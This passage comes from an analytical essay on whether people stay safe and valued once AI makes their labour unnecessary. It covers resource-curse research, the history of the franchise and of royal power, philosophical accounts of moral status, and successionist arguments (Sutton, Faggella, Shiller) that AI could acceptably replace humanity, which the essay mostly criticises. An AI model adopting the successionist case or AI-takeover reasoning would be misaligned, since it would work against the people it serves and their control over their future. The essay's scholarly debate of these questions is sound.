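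Ross finds strong evidence that petroleum helps dictatorships last. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. He also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil reduces democracy. The link is unlikely to arise from bad government leading to more drilling, because oil companies avoid badly governed countries. Their avoidance should make any harm from oil look smaller than it is.

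Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no curse at all. Most earlier studies had compared countries with each other over the past few decades. The trouble with this design is that Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country through time, using data that went back as far as 1800. Simplified, their approach was to estimate

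$$D_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta R_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $D_{it}$ is how democratic country $i$ was in year $t$ and $R_{it}$ is its resource income. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything that is permanently different about the country, $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever affected all countries that year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains. A resource curse would make $\beta$ negative, and they found no sign that it was.

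This design controls for fixed differences between countries, but it assumes that $\beta$ has been the same for two centuries. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data but let $\beta$ change around 1980. They found a large curse after that date but no strong evidence of one before it. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as producers.

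Their explanation is that a handful of Western companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. They also criticise Haber and Menaldo's separate analysis of 53 resource-rich countries. Most of those countries became more democratic over time, but countries without oil did so faster, so the oil states still fell behind.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger argument, since money that a government never receives can't make it independent of its people. But the evidence remains observational. Waldner and Smith warn in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that comparisons between countries mislead if oil affects which countries survive to appear in the data. A small oil-rich monarchy might have survived as a separate state only because of its oil. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge recent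 oil discoveries haven't transformed its politics as the theory predicts.

If AI profits go to private companies that pay little tax, governments will still depend on taxing people. The danger Drago and Laine describe grows when governments tax those companies heavily or own them.

Norway shows that a country can receive oil money and remain a democracy. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway had honest courts, a free press and a stable democracy before it found oil. Few countries could build such institutions quickly, but many rich democracies already have them. Ross reports that studies disagree about whether oil weakens existing democracies, and some find that it makes them more stable. But Norway's government still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, so it has never stopped needing workers.

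Losing democracy is also very different from dying. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had dictators and about $8,000 of resource income per person. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who feared a revolt bought people off with public services, while rulers who felt safe kept the money.

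The Gulf monarchies are also evidence against the idea that being needed keeps people safe. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Citizens get the generous benefits even though their labour matters far less, while foreigners can lose their right to stay when they lose their jobs.

### Workers, soldiers and the vote

The fear of revolt also helps explain why rich elites gave poorer people the vote, and with it power over taxes, as Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Suppose the poor can organise a revolution only one year in ten. The rich can promise them higher benefits forever, but everybody knows the rich will keep that promise only in years when revolt is possible. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then enforce it in the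 other years too.

Britain fits this account fairly well. After riots in 1830 and 1831, the Reform Act of 1832 enlarged the electorate from about 490,000 to about 800,000, and Earl Grey, the prime minister, said openly that he wanted to prevent a revolution. The account fits women's suffrage less well. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski found that poorer men usually won the vote under threat of unrest, but women more often won it because parties hoped for their support.

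Governments also needed men for their armies. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that top tax rates rose most in countries that fought wars with mass armies. Extending the vote had much less effect. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage explain the wartime increases more by fairness than by bargaining. People thought that if the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it should also take money from the rich, who were often profiting from the war.

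Being needed as a soldier was hardly safe, though. The First World War killed about nine million of them.

These histories give some idea of what happens to such gains when the need disappears. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Many other things had changed by then, but the fall fits Scheve and Stasavage's theory. Nobody lost the vote, however. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory helps explain why, since the vote was valuable because it would outlast the threat that produced it.

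In 1973 the American government still needed workers and taxpayers, and it still had to consider that people might riot. If AI surveillance and autonomous weapons ended governments' fear of revolt, people who already had the vote might keep it, but people in dictatorships could no longer use that fear to win it, as others did.

### People supported without working

Rich countries spend a great deal on people who don't work. The average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, spends nearly 8% of national income on public pensions, and Italy spends about twice that share. The average member also spends roughly 2% on benefits for families with children and about 2% on benefits for disability, sickness and injury. These figures leave out schools and most medical care.

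Self-interest explains some of this. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and workers who pay for pensions expect to receive their own. Governments can treat spending on children as an investment, since most children grow up to pay taxes. Care for people with severe lifelong disabilities is a better test of generosity. Their relatives work and vote, but many strangers also think it would be monstrous to abandon them.

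This protection has failed before. Official propaganda in Nazi Germany listed what a disabled person cost the taxpayer. Officials sent institutions questionnaires asking, among other things, what work each patient could do, and doctors used the answers to help choose whom to kill. By August 1941 they had gassed about 70,000 people. In total, probably about 250,000 disabled people were killed under Nazi rule.

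That August, Clemens von Galen, the Bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe once they grew old or were injured at work or in war. Hitler stopped the gassings within weeks, though staff went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Galen's argument worked partly because his listeners could imagine becoming unproductive themselves, a reason to listen that an AI system wouldn't have.

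### Peoples whose land mattered more than their labour

Settlers in the American state of Georgia wanted the Cherokee people's land, which contained gold, and had little use for their labour. The Cherokee had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. The American government still forced about 16,000 of them to move west in 1838 and 1839, and perhaps 4,000 died. People who expect property rights to protect humanity from more powerful AI systems need to explain why the outcome would be different.

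German South West Africa, now Namibia, is unusual because officials argued openly about whether they needed the people they were fighting. When the Herero rebelled in 1904, Governor Theodor Leutwein objected to wiping them out, partly because the colony needed them to raise cattle and do other work. General Lothar von Trotha issued an extermination order anyway. Berlin later withdrew it, and the authorities forced survivors to work in camps, where a large share of them died. A count in 1911 found about 15,000 Herero, compared with perhaps 80,000 before the war.

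Population figures from conquests need careful interpretation, because disease killed enormous numbers of people even where the conquerors wanted workers. The Spanish relied heavily on Indigenous labour in central Mexico, yet the Indigenous population there fell by roughly 80–90% in a century.

Slavery is the clearest case of people who were needed but not safe. Slave traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships to the Americas, and nearly two million died on the way. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths outnumbered births for generations, and owners bought replacements. Owners needed enslaved workers as a group but could replace any one of them. Being needed protects people only when replacing them costs more than treating them decently, and AI would lower the cost of replacing almost everyone.

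### How kings lost their power

Kulveit's comparison with the British king raises a different possibility, that people could keep their titles but gradually lose their power. Customs officers have collected duties in the monarch's name since the 13th century. Medieval kings had a large say in setting them and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has neither power.

Critics of the comparison reply that monarchs lost power largely through force or the threat of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649 after a civil war. James II fled in 1688, and his successors accepted tighter limits on their power. The American colonists won independence from George III by war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs peacefully gave up much of their remaining power, but they knew what had happened to kings who resisted. If AI followed this pattern, it would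 take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which looks more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

Another explanation is that kings became less useful. Medieval lords needed somebody to settle their disputes, and a king who displeased enough of them could lose his throne. Persuasion may also have helped, since some aristocrats read Voltaire and other critics of the old order and came to agree with them. AI could persuade people in power in the same way. But Voltaire had few rivals as witty as he was, whereas anyone defending human control could use AI to write equally persuasive material.

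Force best explains the largest losses of royal power, but some powers lapsed through disuse. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708, though no law abolished the right to refuse. This supports Kulveit's point that formal authority can become empty, but here that happened only after violence had settled who would win a confrontation.

The fate of royal families after they stopped being needed had little to do with their usefulness. The British state gave its monarchy £132 million in 2025–26, whereas the Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II, his wife and their five children in 1918.

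### Usefulness compared with law, force and moral concern

People can be protected because others need their labour or because they have secure legal or political standing. Sorting the human cases by whether people had one, both or neither of these protections helps to separate their effects.

| | Secure standing | Little or no standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour needed** | Workers in industrial democracies | Enslaved Africans, foreign workers in the Gulf |
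| **Labour not needed** | Pensioners, severely disabled people in rich countries today, Gulf citizens | The Cherokee in Georgia, disabled people under the Nazis |

Secure standing makes a much larger difference to people's safety than usefulness does. Pensioners are about as safe from being killed as workers are, while enslaved people died in huge numbers even though they were valuable to their owners. Usefulness seems to matter most for people without secure standing, but it protected even them poorly. The strong version of the survival argument, that nobody has a reason to protect people they don't need, is therefore wrong about human societies.

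Usefulness and force helped many people first gain secure standing. Poor men got the vote partly because elites feared them, and mass armies strengthened the case for taxing the rich. Law, habit and moral concern have mostly preserved those gains since. We can't measure from this history how much each factor contributed, and these cases aren't a random sample.

Every protected group in the table also had the support of people who were still needed, which limits the comparison with AI. Barnett's comparison with retirement has the same limit. If AI replaced everybody's labour at once, law and moral concern would have to protect people without that support. These might be enough, especially where the people in charge were still human, but the Cherokee were forced off their land even though the law was on their side.

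## Philosophical arguments on whether human worth depends on ability

If nobody needs people's work, their safety may depend on whether those in power still think people matter. Many explanations of why human beings matter mention abilities, even though almost everyone would say that a person's worth has nothing to do with how clever or skilled they are. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states that everyone is born equal in dignity, then adds that people are "endowed with reason and conscience". If people matter because they can reason, AI that reasons better than they do seems to weaken the case for human worth.

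### The case that worth tracks ability

Most people treat animals in ways they would never treat humans. Surgeons repair human hearts with valves from pigs, but nobody suggests using human parts to repair pigs. Defenders of this difference usually point to abilities such as planning a life, acting on reasons and being self-aware. If those abilities put people above pigs, a being with far more of them would seem to rank above people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if extra ability stopped counting at exactly the human level.

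To explore whether worth depends on ability, McMahan (2009) imagines "supra-persons" in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*. Their genetically enhanced minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He asks about their moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests count morally in their own right. One test of status is how much good would justify sacrificing someone. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, while killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

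These numbers are only illustrations, but the inequality in them is fairly mild. If 900 supra-persons count for as much as 1,000 people, each supra-person counts for about 1.1 people. That inequality is far smaller than the one between people and pigs implied by how people treat pigs.

McMahan writes about enhanced humans, who would certainly have experiences, and he assumes that they would live longer and be capable of greater well-being. An AI system could outperform every physicist at physics without being capable of any well-being, so his argument applies to AI only if AI has the abilities that matter morally.

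Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema* that calling AI "superhuman" reduces being human to completing tasks efficiently, and leaves out things like feeling, caring and deciding what is worth doing. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but people don't call it superhuman. Her criticism is a good reason not to infer anything about worth from test scores. But it doesn't rule out a future AI that does feel and care, which would be a much harder case.

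### Ranking lower and mattering less

Even if human worth depended on ability, the arrival of AI would not necessarily lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score 100 for whatever ability matters and an AI scores 1,000. Human worth would fall if it depended on how people's scores compare with the AI's, but not if it depended only on their own scores, which would still be 100.

| View of worth | Person before AI | Person after AI | The AI |
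|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who scores above 10 counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone above 10 counts once, and everyone above 500 counts twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worth is proportional to ability | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Worth is ability as a fraction of the highest score | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Only the last view implies that a person's worth would fall, and it has absurd results. The birth of a great genius would make everyone else matter less, and her death would make them matter more again.

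In *Equality and Respect*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that a bad life is bad in itself, and that the existence of better lives elsewhere does not make it worse. He holds that people should judge their lives by how well those lives suit their own abilities and needs. By that standard, the arrival of a cleverer being does not make a good life worse.

The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has more than eight billion now, so each person's share of humanity has shrunk by about seven-eighths. No one has concluded from this that each person is worth less. This weighs against the argument that people would be worth less if AI made them a smaller share of everything that matters.

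The two middle views still give people reason to worry, because if an AI counted for more than a person, people would lose more often when their interests conflicted with its own. In McMahan's example, an ordinary person's worth hasn't changed, but it is now permissible to sacrifice her for 900 beings instead of 1,000. Anyone who says AI would make people "matter less" might reasonably mean this.

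### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and it has dignity if nothing can. "Skill and industry in labor have a market price", he wrote, while wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price", which comes from the enjoyment they give. He thought that keeping promises and helping others on principle have dignity.

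On this account, AI that wrote better software and funnier jokes would lower the price of human programmers and comedians without affecting anyone's dignity. Dignity doesn't depend on results either, because someone who sincerely tries to help and fails has shown the same good will as someone who succeeds.

Kant considered what would happen if people lived alongside a being with unlimited abilities. His "realm of ends" is an ideal community whose members treat each other as ends in themselves, never merely as tools. The community can have a supreme head "without need and without limitation of faculties", presumably God. The head's superiority doesn't lower the status of ordinary members, who are still ends in themselves and have the same duties as one another.

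Kant doesn't entirely separate worth from ability. He attributes dignity to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality", an ability newborn babies don't yet have. He also attributes it to every rational being, human or not, so an AI that could choose its own principles and act on them would have dignity too. Whether training could produce such an AI is disputed. Its developers would have shaped its principles, but parents and schools also shape people's principles.

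Bader's *The dignity of humanity* treats dignity as a status, not an amount of value. Having it makes someone a member of the group for whom moral principles have to work. Citizenship is similar, since a brilliant citizen is no more a citizen than anyone else, and admitting talented immigrants doesn't weaken anyone's citizenship.

### Rawls's range property

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, gave the best-known account of how equal standing can rest on unequal abilities. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he based equality on the capacity to have a conception of a good life and the capacity to have a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but he argued that everyone who has them to a minimum degree is owed equal justice.

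He called this a "range property" and explained it with a circle. A point lies inside a circle of radius 1 if

$$x^2 + y^2 < 1$$

All points inside a circle are equally inside it, whether they are near the centre or near the edge. An AI with an extraordinary sense of justice would be closer to the centre, but it would be no more inside the circle than anyone else, and it wouldn't push anyone out.

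The obvious objection is that this looks arbitrary. If a sense of justice matters enough to give people rights, why doesn't having more of it give them more rights? The philosopher Richard Arneson has developed this objection at length.

The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that respecting people involves declining to measure them, an idea he called "opacity respect" in a 2011 article. Once someone has the minimum capacities needed to be an agent, the state should treat her as opaque and not grade those capacities any further. Polling officials, for example, check a voter's name but don't ask how well she understands inflation. Parts of the American South once required literacy tests and used them to keep Black citizens from voting.

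*Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter 2021) argues that basing equality on a property people share doesn't require pretending that everyone is equally able. There can be good reasons to focus on that property while admitting that people differ. Carter also holds that people create moral and political status together and ought to tie it to the shared property.

Opacity, the refusal to assess how able people are, can't apply everywhere, because employers and universities could hardly work without grading people. It fits best where the state decides who has basic rights. AI could make opacity harder to maintain even there, because it could easily estimate how good each citizen's judgement is from what they write and buy. And if people create status by treating each other in a certain way, they can also remove it by treating each other differently.

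### Whether there could be a second threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancing people wouldn't raise their moral status. In the passages McMahan quotes, Buchanan says that improving someone's practical reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. He says people already differ a great deal in these capacities, and no one is tempted to give up equality because of it. He concludes that equal status is compatible with many inequalities, "including inequalities in the very characteristics that confer moral status".

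McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about merely improving existing capacities, but he thinks enough improvement might produce new ones. Human self-awareness seems to have emerged from the gradual development of capacities that animals already had, so a difference of degree seems to have become a difference of kind at least once. He suggests two capacities that supra-persons might have and people might lack. One is a strong form of free will, which many people believe they have but many philosophers think they don't. The other is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. Either might justify a second threshold, with supra-persons above it.

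Other philosophers disagree about whether radically enhanced people would have a higher status. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases status on respect for persons is committed to saying they would. David DeGrazia claimed that such beings would have as much reason to rank themselves above unenhanced people as people have to rank themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, replies that this presupposes the falsity of Buchanan's principle that all persons have equal status.

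Wilson's reply shows that DeGrazia hasn't refuted the principle, but a defender of equality still has to justify having a single threshold and placing it where they do. Buchanan's best answer is accountability. Some beings can give reasons, listen to them and hold each other responsible, which makes possible a relationship of promises, complaints and apologies that others can't join. The threshold works like a driving test, where anyone who passes may drive and a perfect score brings no extra rights.

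But accountability also comes in degrees. A three-year-old can learn not to hit other children, and a dog can learn not to bite visitors. Any exact line will separate individuals who barely differ. McMahan uses this kind of argument against absolute moral prohibitions, because they attach enormous importance to trivial differences, and it also works against sharp thresholds. A threshold can be vague and still put most adults clearly above it. Such a threshold would protect most people from being demoted by AI, but not those near it.

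### The argument from disability

If being outperformed by AI lowered people's worth, being outperformed by other people would too. Most people are already worse than someone else at almost everything they do, and many people with cognitive disabilities are worse than most other people at nearly every task an employer would pay for. If people with these disabilities are worth as much as anyone else, being outperformed doesn't lower a person's worth.

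This is probably the most persuasive argument against the worth claim, because few people are willing to accept that disabled people have less worth. The claim is dangerous even as speculation, because anyone who accepted it as a reason to neglect humanity in the age of AI would also have accepted a reason to neglect disabled people now.

Some philosophers question whether everyone has equal status. *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) describes meeting two of them, McMahan and Peter Singer, at a conference on cognitive disability where much of the audience was hostile to their views. McMahan pointed out there that most people agree killing a human being is worse than killing a squirrel. He argued that if the reason isn't a soul or a divine spark, it has to be something like cognitive capacity.

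The difficulty is greatest for people whose cognitive capacities, and potential to develop them, are no greater than a chimpanzee's. McMahan observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody would allow them to kill a severely disabled person for that purpose. He argues that no one has shown how to reconcile these two beliefs, and concludes that people who campaign for the rights of severely disabled people ought to become vegetarians.

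The moral status of severely disabled people can be used to support either side in the debate about AI. Someone who is sure that they have full status already accepts that an enormous gap in ability needn't affect status, and so has little reason to think that a gap between people and AI would. But if neither gap matters, the most capable AI and the most disabled person would have the same status, even though the gap in ability between them could be more than twice the gap between people and animals. Some people find this conclusion inspiring, and others find it impossible to believe.

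A threshold based on reason doesn't separate all human beings from other animals, because one high enough to exclude chimpanzees also excludes some human beings, and one low enough to include every human being also includes many animals.

Equal status also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Health systems often compare treatments by the number of extra years they give patients, and count a year in poor health as less than a full year. If a year with some disability counts as 0.7, ten extra years count as seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that supporters say this is consistent with everyone's equal status. But a disabled patient might still go without treatment. Governments could similarly declare people and AI systems equal, then use a similar calculation to divide electricity between them.

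### Relationships, species and sentience

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, thinks that worth depends partly on human relationships, such as being somebody's child, and not only on what goes on inside someone's head. This view protects people who would fail any test of reasoning, and everyone else too, however capable AI becomes. The usual objection is that a mother's love gives her a reason to care for her daughter, but it is less clear what reason it gives a stranger. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* examines the dispute between Kittay and McMahan and concludes that neither can prove the other wrong. It argues that the real justification for each position is a deep conviction about who must belong to the community of moral equals.

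The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought people needn't apologise for valuing others because they are human. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006 after his death, he argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. He held that people matter to people, and that "she's a human being" is a good reason to help someone. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better if they took charge of humanity. He thought it would then be reasonable to ask which side a person was on.

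Singer replied that racists can appeal to loyalty in the same way. Williams had tried to answer this in advance by arguing that even most racists don't treat "he's white" as a sufficient reason. They feel they must invent claims about intelligence or character to support it, whereas people offer "he's human" as a reason without further support. This is true of how people talk, but they have had little practice justifying their preference for humans to beings who could argue back.

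Williams's argument gives human beings a reason to value humanity that no improvement in AI could remove, but that reason does not apply to an AI. An AI with a similar loyalty to its own kind would, if anything, favor AIs over humans.

Singer himself bases moral status on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. On this view, being better at algebra is irrelevant, and an AI that feels nothing has no moral status, however capable it is. A sentient AI's suffering would count as much as equal human suffering. If it could suffer or enjoy things far more intensely than people do, its interests might often outweigh theirs, though people's pains would still count for as much as before. In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick used a "utility monster" of this kind as an objection to utilitarianism.

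### Religious accounts of dignity

Many religious believers accept the explanation that McMahan set aside in his squirrel example. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. It rests on the Catholic teaching that God made human beings in his image and loves each of them. The Vatican had already applied this teaching to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), warning that comparing machines too closely with people encourages us to value people for the work they can do. It argued that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or success.

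This account covers babies, severely disabled people and everyone a machine outperforms, without needing a threshold of ability. But it may still tie worth to ability, depending on what the image of God consists of, and theologians disagree about that. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic philosopher, located it chiefly in the intellect. Others understand it as a relationship with God or a role God gave humanity, and these readings fit better with the claim that ability doesn't matter.

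It convinces mainly believers, which is a practical weakness. But more than half of the world's people belong to religions that teach something similar, so it may do more to protect people's standing than any philosopher's argument.

### AI systems as additional equals

A threshold for moral worth based on reason or accountability could admit AI systems. Admitting them wouldn't reduce the moral worth of humans, just as giving women the vote didn't reduce that of men, although it did roughly halve each man's share of the votes.

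That effect could be far larger with AI because developers can copy AI systems. If eight billion people voted alongside 80 billion AI systems, people would cast about 9% of the ballots. Each person would still have the same worth as before and as each AI, but humanity would have lost control of the government. Accepting AI systems as moral equals therefore doesn't settle what political rights they should have. It also doesn't settle whether it would be acceptable for them to replace humanity.

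### Whether achievements lose their value

Having moral worth doesn't give anybody something worthwhile to do. Someone could be certain of her dignity and still feel that her efforts were pointless because a machine could do everything better. This is a worry about felt worth, and partly about whether her efforts really would be pointless.

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful and that AI threatens it. They compare the problem to the "responsibility gap", the worry that when an autonomous machine causes harm there may be nobody to blame. In an achievement gap, something good happens but nobody deserves the credit.

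The philosopher Gwen Bradford holds that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes some result. A doctor who works out a rare diagnosis from a confusing set of symptoms has achieved something. If an AI makes the diagnosis and the doctor clicks "approve", the patient benefits at least as much, but the doctor has done nothing difficult and the result no longer comes from her skill.

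The case is different if the AI could have made the diagnosis but she made it herself. Her work was as hard and as skilful as it would have been without the AI, but it made less difference. Suppose a scientist discovers a vaccine that saves 1,000 lives a day. Her work saves about 3.65 million lives if nobody else would have found the vaccine for ten years, but only 1,000 if an AI would have found it the next day.

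People's work can be redundant even without AI. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so the world would have had the theory without Darwin, yet most people still think Darwin achieved something extraordinary. An achievement seems to keep the value that comes from difficulty and skill when a machine could do the same work better, though it loses much of the value that comes from being needed.

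AI might also make new kinds of achievement possible. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes two versions of Danaher and Nyholm's thesis. The weak version, that automation will create some achievement gaps, is hard to deny. The strong version, that automation will leave people with less achievement at work overall, depends on whether AI also lets people attempt things that used to be beyond them, such as a lone biologist running a project that once took a large laboratory. If AI eventually does those projects too, they will no longer make up for the lost achievement, at least in paid work.

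### Games and purpose in a solved world

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits argued that if machines met every need and answered every question, games would be all that was left to do, and that such a life would be ideal. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid the easiest way of getting it there because she wants to play golf.

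A better way to reach a game's goal does not make the game less worth playing. People still climb Mount Everest even though a French pilot landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005. They also still play chess, although no person can beat the best programs.

Suits himself saw a difficulty. One of his characters wants to build houses in a world where anyone can have a house by wishing for it. He can still build them, but only as a kind of game. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines that many people would find life worthless if they believed they were only playing, and would persuade themselves that their handmade houses were better than machine-made ones.

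In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to work, from deep redundancy, in which they no longer need to make an effort at anything. In a technologically mature world, a drug could replace exercise, a brain implant could replace study, and a robot might look after a child better than its parents could. Hobbies that people justify by their benefits would lose that justification too.

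Bostrom thinks quite a lot would remain. People could still enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty and take part in traditions. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as game players do, or give purposes to each other. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a recording by a better singer won't do. Her wish gives him a purpose that, unlike a golfer's goal, he didn't make up, and that AI can't fulfill for him however well it sings. Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs" rely on the same sort of preference.

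Purposes like these are smaller than curing a disease or ending a famine, and someone whose life centred on that larger work would lose something real if AI took it over. But a doctor who spent her career fighting malaria wanted the disease gone. If AI eradicated it, she might miss the work badly but would have no good reason to want the disease back.

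## Arguments that AI could acceptably replace humanity

Suppose everyone alive today lives a long and happy life, but nobody has any more children. The last person dies in about 120 years. Nobody has killed anyone or treated anyone as worthless, yet most people would feel that something terrible had happened, even if they struggled to say to whom. Someone can therefore believe that every person has full moral worth and still wonder how much it matters that humanity continues. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, builds on that doubt.

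Few people hold this view, but some of them are influential in AI. Sigal Samuel, in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building AI good enough to succeed us. When one speaker suggested that AI could remain a tool, the organiser told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

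### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

The most familiar image of successionism, intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, comes from *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) quotes him describing such machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec thought humanity should give them every advantage and bow out once it could no longer contribute.

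Comparing AI to humanity's children gives people a reason to wish AI well, but not to die out to make room for it. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but a couple who adopt a brilliant daughter don't conclude that their other children should have no descendants.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide how the world should go. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at human-level intelligence. And over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He counts technologically augmented humans as possible successors too.

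The last of Sutton's four steps is doubtful, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries. Even if all four are right, succession wouldn't be good just because it was inevitable. Death is inevitable too, and people still go to the doctor to delay it. Sutton welcomes succession because he thinks the universe would be moving from things that copy themselves, such as plants and animals, to things that intelligent beings design. He says people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of.

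Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, so kinship wouldn't be much comfort if the next generation were going to be Nazis. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. But the first step of his argument is that nobody can decide how the world should go, and if that is true, nobody can make sure that AI replaces only people who consent.

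According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity. He said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". His answer doesn't address most people's objections to extinction, which aren't about DNA.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, thinks an AI would need more than intelligence to replace humanity acceptably. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to take their place. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once believed in human replacement himself, says that Faggella values "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, and that Faggella sees a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. In Faggella's *Martin Rees*,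 one of a series of interviews about successors, the British cosmologist would accept people stepping aside only if the AI were conscious.

Faggella defines a worthy successor as something people would want, so almost anyone could accept that one would be welcome. It is much harder to show that an AI built by a company under commercial pressure would qualify, or to say who should judge.

### Shiller's argument

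The most careful defence of replacement comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant quality that human minds have, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. Artificial minds could therefore have much better lives than people do.
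3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would do more good if they supported artificial minds.
4. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out through falling births, in relative comfort.
6. So humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial minds.

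Shiller claims that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he leaves open whether it is a duty. He rules out forcing it on anyone, and he doesn't say that anybody should be barred from having children.

Shiller defends the fourth premise with a comparison to climate change. Burning coal affects where people live and whom they meet, and so which children are born. Someone born in a hotter world in 2150 can't complain that burning coal made her worse off, because without it she would not have existed. Most people still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain today. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future worse by changing who lives in it, it is hard to see why we would have no reason to make it better in the same way.

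The claim that replacement would require little sacrifice is more questionable. Many people want children and grandchildren, and many care about work that others will carry on after they die. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that the hope that humanlike lives will continue after our own helps make life meaningful, and that artificial offspring could help fulfil it. This supports Shiller's view that the last generation needn't despair. But artificial offspring could fulfil the same hope while human beings were still around, so the hope isn't a reason for extinction.

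Voluntary extinction would also be very hard to complete. Suppose 99% of people decided to have no children, while the remaining 1% had four per couple and raised them to do the same. That 1%, about 80 million people, would double every 30-year generation and reach eight billion in about 200 years. Unless virtually everyone agreed, extinction would require the force that Shiller rejects.

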